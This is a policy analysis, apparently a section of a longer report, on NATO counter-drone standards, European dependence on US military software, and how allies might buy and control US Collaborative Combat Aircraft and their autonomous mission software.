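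NATO has published much less about what went wrong. In its accounts of these four trials, it gives no pass rates and names no products that failed. Some systems presumably did worse than others in the Netherlands, since NCIA took the best performers to Latvia. Companies might stay away if NATO publicized every fault, but an anonymous list of common failures, such as lost tracks or mismatched clocks, would be more useful to buyers than a count of participants.

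In March 2026 the United States and Britain took a quicker route than a new STANAG by signing a declaration of intent to set common data standards for counter-drone systems (Scher, 2026, *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards*). The US task force running the effort will require products to meet the standards before it admits them to its online marketplace. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll hoped to add five more countries within weeks and to open the marketplace to as many as 25 by the summer.

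Tying the standard to sales should work faster than waiting for countries to ratify an agreement, because a company that ignores the standard loses customers. But the declaration only committed the two governments to establishing standards, and the announcement did not name a data format. Britain already has one called SAPIENT, which links autonomous sensors with the weapons or jammers that respond to them. Allison reports that defense minister Al Carns told Parliament forces had used it at NATO's summit in The Hague.

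### NATO's spending commitments

At the Ankara summit in July 2026, NATO allies promised to invest more than $40 billion in counter-drone capabilities over five years and to train five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027. NATO's published text of these commitments does not give the current number of operators, divide the $40 billion among countries, or separate new money from existing plans.

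The plan includes a NATO marketplace for counter-drone systems, alongside national ones. NATO says products on it will be "NATO-tested" and "NATO-compatible". If its tests differ from those for the American marketplace, companies may have to pass both, and the market could become divided even though the standards were meant to unite it. NATO already has five ranges for such tests, in Latvia, Finland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Italy, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO accelerates counter drone testing and capacity*.

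NATO is extending its shared flight-training program, which now has 20 member countries and 16 centers, to drone operators. This training could help with what STANAG 4586 leaves out. Operators who have trained together are more likely to understand how a partner's drone will respond to an order, as long as the courses use more than one country's equipment.

### Who defines the architecture

In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, the allies also agreed to develop an "interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud". This raises a harder political question than a STANAG does, because a shared cloud may not let each country keep its own software, as a message standard does.

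*NATO's digital arsenal*, an article from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, explains why militaries want to share raw sensor data as well as messages. Link 16, NATO's long-established data link, mostly carries finished tracks. A radar's own computer decides which echoes are aircraft and discards the rest as clutter. Some of those discarded echoes could reveal a small drone if software combined them with data from other sensors, but that requires raw data from many countries and a common system to process it.

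The main argument for using American systems is speed. The United States has done more of this work than any ally except Ukraine, as ECFR accepts, and building a rival system would be expensive. Agreeing on everything in committee is slow. STANAG 4817 was in sea trials by 2024 and still seems to have had no ratified edition two years later, while Russian drones were already crossing into allied airspace.

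ECFR fears that the speed would leave Europeans dependent on whoever maintains the software, who decides when to update it and which new weapons it will accept. European drone makers told ECFR that they could not see substantial parts of the source code for a nominally open-source US architecture for uncrewed aircraft. American export rules could also restrict what Europeans sell or how they fight. Britain and France gave Ukraine their own Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles, but Ukraine at first could not use them against targets inside Russia because the mission-planning software and data needed Washington's approval.

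The missile example is strong evidence because it concerns an actual operation and a European-built weapon. It also shows that a single component can make a weapon dependent on another country. A European drone with a European warhead might still need American permission if it relied on American planning software.

ECFR's model for avoiding that dependence is Delta, Ukraine's command system, which combines data from drones, radars and intelligence for every branch of the armed forces. Ukraine ordered its use at all levels in August 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025). Earlier, CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* found other systems in wide use alongside Delta, including Kropyva, which first became popular with artillery units.

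Delta can also work with allied equipment. Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024) reports that Ukrainian specialists tested it at NATO's annual command-systems event in 2024. dev.ua reported that in Portugal the next year, Delta coordinated the whole multinational team that played the enemy. Allied Command Transformation told Janes that Delta follows NATO standards but that the alliance had not adopted it.

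These tests are good evidence that a system from outside the United States can connect to NATO's systems, but weaker evidence that Europe could copy Delta's success. Ukraine built Delta under one government, in a war that gave every unit a reason to share data. NATO's European members have separate governments, secrecy rules and defense industries, and some would be reluctant to put raw intelligence into a common system, whoever built it. If they adopted Delta itself, they would depend on Ukraine for updates, although Ukraine would have less power to exploit that dependence than the United States would.

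ECFR proposes that every participating government be able to read the source code, and that an independent multinational body certify and distribute the software. The Linux Foundation does something similar for Linux, an operating system that many competing companies use. If the United States refuses, ECFR wants the EU to build its own architecture with Canada, Norway, Britain and Ukraine.

The proposal is attractive but could be slow, since a body that answers to many governments might take months to approve a change that Ukrainian engineers would make in a week. It seems sensible to treat message formats separately from software that chooses targets or controls weapons. Allies can adopt common formats quickly, whoever wrote them, as long as the formats are public and any company can use them. They should be much stricter about the software, and insist on access to the code and the right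 to keep running their own copy if the supplier withdraws support. A government that cannot examine the software would also struggle to carry out a proper weapon review.

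## Buying uncrewed combat aircraft with allies

A government that wants to examine a drone's software or keep running it without the supplier has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. Several air forces are close to buying a new kind of drone, a jet that flies alongside crewed fighters and takes orders from their pilots. The largest program is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Its possible missions include air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare and reconnaissance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025).

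### The American aircraft in late 2026

On June 17, 2026, the Air Force gave production contracts to both companies that had built prototypes, General Atomics for the FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril for the FQ-44A Fury. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the two companies will build at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. The exact price is secret, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the purchase, said the Air Force was meeting its goal of a third of the price of an F-35 fighter, or under roughly $30 million.

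By September, the Air Force wanted to have at least 500 collaborative combat aircraft by 2032, according to Trevithick (2026). If it has only about 150 at the end of 2030, it will need about 350 more in roughly two years.

In April a YFQ-42A crashed in California shortly after takeoff. Test flights stopped for about six weeks and resumed in May with a software fix, a month before the production contract. Helfrich said the crash had not influenced the decision to choose two companies.

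Each type has since fired one AIM-120, an American radar-guided air-to-air missile. The Fury fired from under a wing in July, and the Vengeance from an internal bay in November. In *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, Rogoway (2026) considers the internal bay a major advantage because missiles carried inside don't add to the aircraft's radar signature. Both shots were at a "digital target", not a real aircraft. They could show that the drone releases a missile safely and passes it the right data, but not how often it would shoot anything down. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), both types were due to fly in an exercise called Emerald Flag in December, and the Air Force promised only "limited details" about it.

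### Australia's Ghost Bat and the choices of other allies

Boeing's Australian subsidiary designed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat and first flew it in 2021. It has gone further than the American aircraft in weapons testing. In December 2025 an MQ-28 fired an AIM-120 at a jet-powered drone and destroyed it. That month Australia announced about A$1.4 billion for the program, including six operational aircraft, but the American order is far larger.

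The Netherlands has joined the American program. According to Air Combat Command, which prepares the US Air Force's fighter units for war, the Dutch defense ministry and the Air Force agreed in April 2026 to acquire prototypes. No ally appears to have ordered production aircraft yet. The US Air Force slide deck *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) includes export versions in a chart of possible future aircraft but gives no terms of sale.

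Other allies have their own projects. Turkey's Kizilelma has shot down an aerial target, and Britain has unveiled a program called Storm Fighter. European companies are starting to put mission software into prototypes, according to Shephard Media's *AI mission-autonomy software integration and partnerships see progress across CCA efforts*.

### How one company's software replaces another's

The US government owns a standard called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which divides a drone's software into flight autonomy and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy comes from the aircraft's maker and keeps the aircraft stable and safe. Mission autonomy works out how to carry out a pilot's order. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force's experimental unit for these drones, calls mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat". If a fighter pilot orders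 a patrol, the mission software plans a route and sends it across a standard interface to the flight software, which moves the controls.

Replacing the mission software takes roughly these steps:

1. A company writes a program that uses the standard interface, with the help of a government software development kit.
2. The aircraft's maker integrates the program, and engineers test the combination in simulation.
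3. An operator switches off the old program while the flight software keeps the aircraft flying safely.
4. The new program takes over, and testers repeat the same maneuvers to compare the two.

Anduril switched a YFQ-44A from one company's autonomy software to another's during a flight on February 24, 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. The aircraft flew to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind software took over and completed a series of tests. Anduril's own Lattice software then repeated the tests before the aircraft landed.

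Sources differ on how long such changes take. *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, Open Arsenal's official page for the standard, promises swaps between aircraft "in hours rather than months". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, a Shield AI manager says that fitting Hivemind to a new type of aircraft takes weeks. Loading an already adapted program might well take hours, while adapting it might take weeks. Neither figure seems to include the retesting that a new program needs before anyone trusts it with weapons.

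The standard has already helped competition. In February the Air Force was not considering Anduril's Lattice for the first batch of aircraft, but in June Anduril won one of three funded software contracts, alongside Shield AI and RTX Collins. The Air Force will choose a main supplier by summer 2027, after two six-month rounds, but it can buy licenses for six years from any of these companies or the three others in the pool. It will pay the full license fee only if the software meets operators' needs, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

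Competition could still fade after 2027, because a company that loses has little reason to keep improving software nobody is buying. Anduril also has a conflict of interest. Aircraft makers are responsible for integrating the mission software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, so Anduril has to make Shield AI's product work well on the Fury while trying to sell its own competing product, Lattice.

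### What remains proprietary

The Air Force published the standard in July 2026, so a foreign company can now design an aircraft or a program to fit it. But an interface specifies which messages pass between two programs, not how either program reaches a decision, so European drone makers' complaint to ECFR about hidden source code would apply here too.

Under US procurement rules, the government's rights to software depend largely on who paid to develop it. The government can usually use code it paid for widely and share it with allies for government purposes, but it normally gets much narrower rights to code developed at a company's expense. Anduril seems to have developed its CCA version of Lattice with its own money, so the Air Force might be unable to give an ally the source code.

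The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* says mission software can be changed rapidly "without impacting airworthiness". This is plausible because the flight software stays the same. But airworthiness means only that the aircraft is safe to fly, and an update to the mission software could still make it much more likely to misidentify an airliner as a bomber.

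### Who authorizes a missile shot

The Air Force's public position is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which does not require a human in the loop. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons", and only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. In the same announcement, General Dale White said the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

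Whether the two statements agree depends on what parameters the pilot can set. In the July test, the software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired, according to TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. Under the US definitions, that engagement was semi-autonomous. If the pilot could instead set parameters such as "any hostile aircraft in this area", the drone would select the target, and the Air Force's promise would mean much less. The Air Force also says that the operator keeps command of the aircraft "at all times", but nobody can guarantee that when communications are jammed.

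In the Australian test, an F/A-18F fighter supplied target data, and an operator on an E-7A radar aircraft authorized the MQ-28 to fire. This keeps a person in the loop and frees the fighter pilot for other work. But the operator sees the target as a track on a screen, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, and depends on the other aircraft having identified it correctly.

### One pilot and several aircraft

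Pilots have begun practicing commanding more than one drone. In July 2025 an F-16 pilot and an F-15E pilot each controlled two XQ-58A drones, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Deploys Open Autonomy System Across YFQ-44A and YFQ-42*. More recently, an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit.

In combat, a pilot with four drones would probably start by giving each one an area or a role. The pilot's display would show what the drones detected, and the pilot would assign a drone to each target and authorize the shot. If eight enemy aircraft approach and each decision takes ten seconds, the pilot needs 80 seconds to make all eight decisions. In that time, two aircraft flying toward each other at 300 meters per second each get 48 kilometers closer.

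The pilot would therefore want to approve several targets together. If the pilot orders the drones to attack "those eight aircraft", a person has still selected the targets, because they are a specific group. If the order is to attack anything that comes through a certain corridor, a person no longer selects the individual targets. The second order would take about as long to give, though, and would be more useful if a ninth aircraft appeared.

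Pilots also need to understand what the software is doing. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, wants them to be able to assess its inputs and outputs intuitively. Jensen hopes to question a language model after each flight about why the drone acted as it did. This could be a convenient way to search the records. But a language model can give a convincing explanation that is wrong, so investigators would do better to start with the aircraft's logs.

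### What an ally should put in the contract

Suppose a European country that flies F-35s wants 24 Furys with American mission software. At just under $30 million each, the aircraft would cost about $700 million, not including software, missiles, spare parts and training.

The country's legal reviewers would want access to the source code, but the company will probably refuse to provide it. They could reasonably accept inspecting the code at the company's premises and running their own tests on the finished program. Mission data may matter just as much, because it includes descriptions of the aircraft and radars that the drone might meet and so largely determines what the software recognizes as an enemy. Britain and Australia prepare mission data for their own F-35s in a joint laboratory at an American base in Florida. That gives them real influence over what their jets recognize, though they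 depend on access to the base. A CCA buyer should also settle who owns the recordings from its flights, since companies will want them to train later versions.

An ally's right to set its own limits on autonomy is worth little if a software update can change them. Putting the limits outside the mission software would be safer. For example, a separate weapons computer could block a missile's release until the ally's own crew entered an approval code for that particular target. This limit would stay in place if the software supplier changed. An American pilot leading a mixed formation could not fire the ally's missiles without the code, which would be inconvenient for the coalition, but the ally presumably wants that control.

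Updates will cause more frequent disputes. The Air Force wants to send new behaviors to its whole uncrewed fleet at once, while an ally may need to repeat its tests and weapon review. If updates come monthly and the ally takes four months to approve each one, its drones will always be about four versions behind. The ally could accept changes to navigation and communications quickly and delay those that affect targeting, provided the supplier delivers them separately. It could also ask that nobody materially change the software without its approval. President Trump's June memorandum requires the same of companies that supply AI to US national security agencies, so Washington would find it hard to call this unreasonable.

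The buyer will also depend on the seller for parts and repairs, which even the seller's own air force can struggle to get. TechRadar's *800 F-35 airplane fleet struggles to justify its $1.6 trillion price tag* reports that the share of American F-35s able to perform all their missions fell from 38 to 25 percent, citing the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Air Force officials partly blamed late software and shortages of spare parts. An ally can buy a large stock of parts in advance. It should also insist on a permanent license to run the software version it has, because a drone whose mission software has expired can fly straight but can't carry out its missions.

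### American export controls

A country buying aircraft from Anduril needs the US government's approval as well as a contract with the company. The government either sells the aircraft itself or licenses Anduril to sell them, and its controls also cover software and technical data. The buyer needs US consent to pass any of these to another country. If the Netherlands wanted a German firm to modify its drones' software, it would probably have to ask the US government first.

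Export controls on large drones used to be especially strict. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries, members refuse by default to export drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. The United States announced in September 2025 that it would treat such sales more like sales of crewed fighters. Since 2024, many defense exports to approved companies in Australia and Britain have not needed a State Department license, though some sensitive technology still does.

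Choosing a European aircraft doesn't by itself free an ally from US export controls, which also apply to foreign weapons with American parts. Sweden needs US consent to export its Gripen fighter because the engine is American, and Britain and France ran into a similar problem with the mission-planning data for the missiles they gave Ukraine.

### What auditors have found

The Air Force says it awarded the CCA production contracts four months early and that the aircraft are ready for full-scale manufacturing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) gives buyers reason to be careful with such statements. It found that the average major US weapon program now takes more than 12 years to deliver a capability, and that 18 of 40 programs that entered a fast-track process between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology.

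GAO's individual program assessments did not include CCA, so these figures describe only comparable programs. GAO recommended that programs begin with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and CCA roughly does the latter by separating the mission software from the aircraft. But the two may finish at different times. The Air Force ordered aircraft a year before it plans to choose the main mission software. It could therefore have finished jets before it has software that can fly them in combat, so the early contract date is little help in predicting when the whole system will work.

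### Buying American, buying European or building at home

| Choice | National control | Operating with US forces | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aircraft and software | Weak over code and updates | Easiest | Dependence on American approval and support |
| American aircraft, own mission software | Strong over targeting, weak over the aircraft | Good if the software follows A-GRA | The buyer has to pay for and test the software |
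| European design | Shared with partner governments | Depends on the interfaces the partners adopt | Probably later delivery |
| Built at home | Strongest, apart from foreign parts and weapons | Depends on the interfaces the country adopts | High cost per aircraft |

Buying the American package makes most sense for a country that expects to fight only alongside the United States and accepts similar rules for autonomous weapons. The aircraft are already in production, and American orders will help pay for improvements. But the country would have much less freedom in a war that the United States did not support.

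European designs spread that dependence among several governments without removing it. Germany blocked sales of the jointly built Eurofighter to Saudi Arabia for years, even though Britain wanted them. The European designs are also less mature. The German company Helsing unveiled its CA-1 Europa in September 2025 and was aiming for a first flight in 2027.

Building at home gives a country the most say over how its drones choose targets and when their software changes, but it is expensive because a single air force buys few aircraft. If development costs $2 billion, that adds $4 million to the cost of each aircraft in an order for 500. In an order for 30, it adds about $67 million each, more than twice the reported price of a CCA. Building the MQ-28 has not made Australia fully independent either, because an American company owns the firm that designed the aircraft, and the missile it fired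 is American.

A mixture of these choices looks best for many medium-sized countries. For example, Airbus announced in 2025 that it would put its own mission system into the American XQ-58A for Germany. An American factory would build the airframe, which is hard to make cheaply in small numbers, and the software that handles targets would stay under European control. The publication of A-GRA should make this easier, because a European program that follows the standard could in principle move to a different aircraft later. However, the US government can still change the standard or refuse to export the aircraft, and European developers must write mission software as good as American software.

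A country that can wait until the summer of 2027 will probably know by then which mission software the US Air Force has chosen and how the first production aircraft perform. It might also have a wider choice, since the Air Force plans to select up to six companies for the program's next phase, according to McDonald in *USAF Fighters PAE*. But waiting would put the country further back in the queue, behind the Air Force, which wants 500 aircraft for itself.
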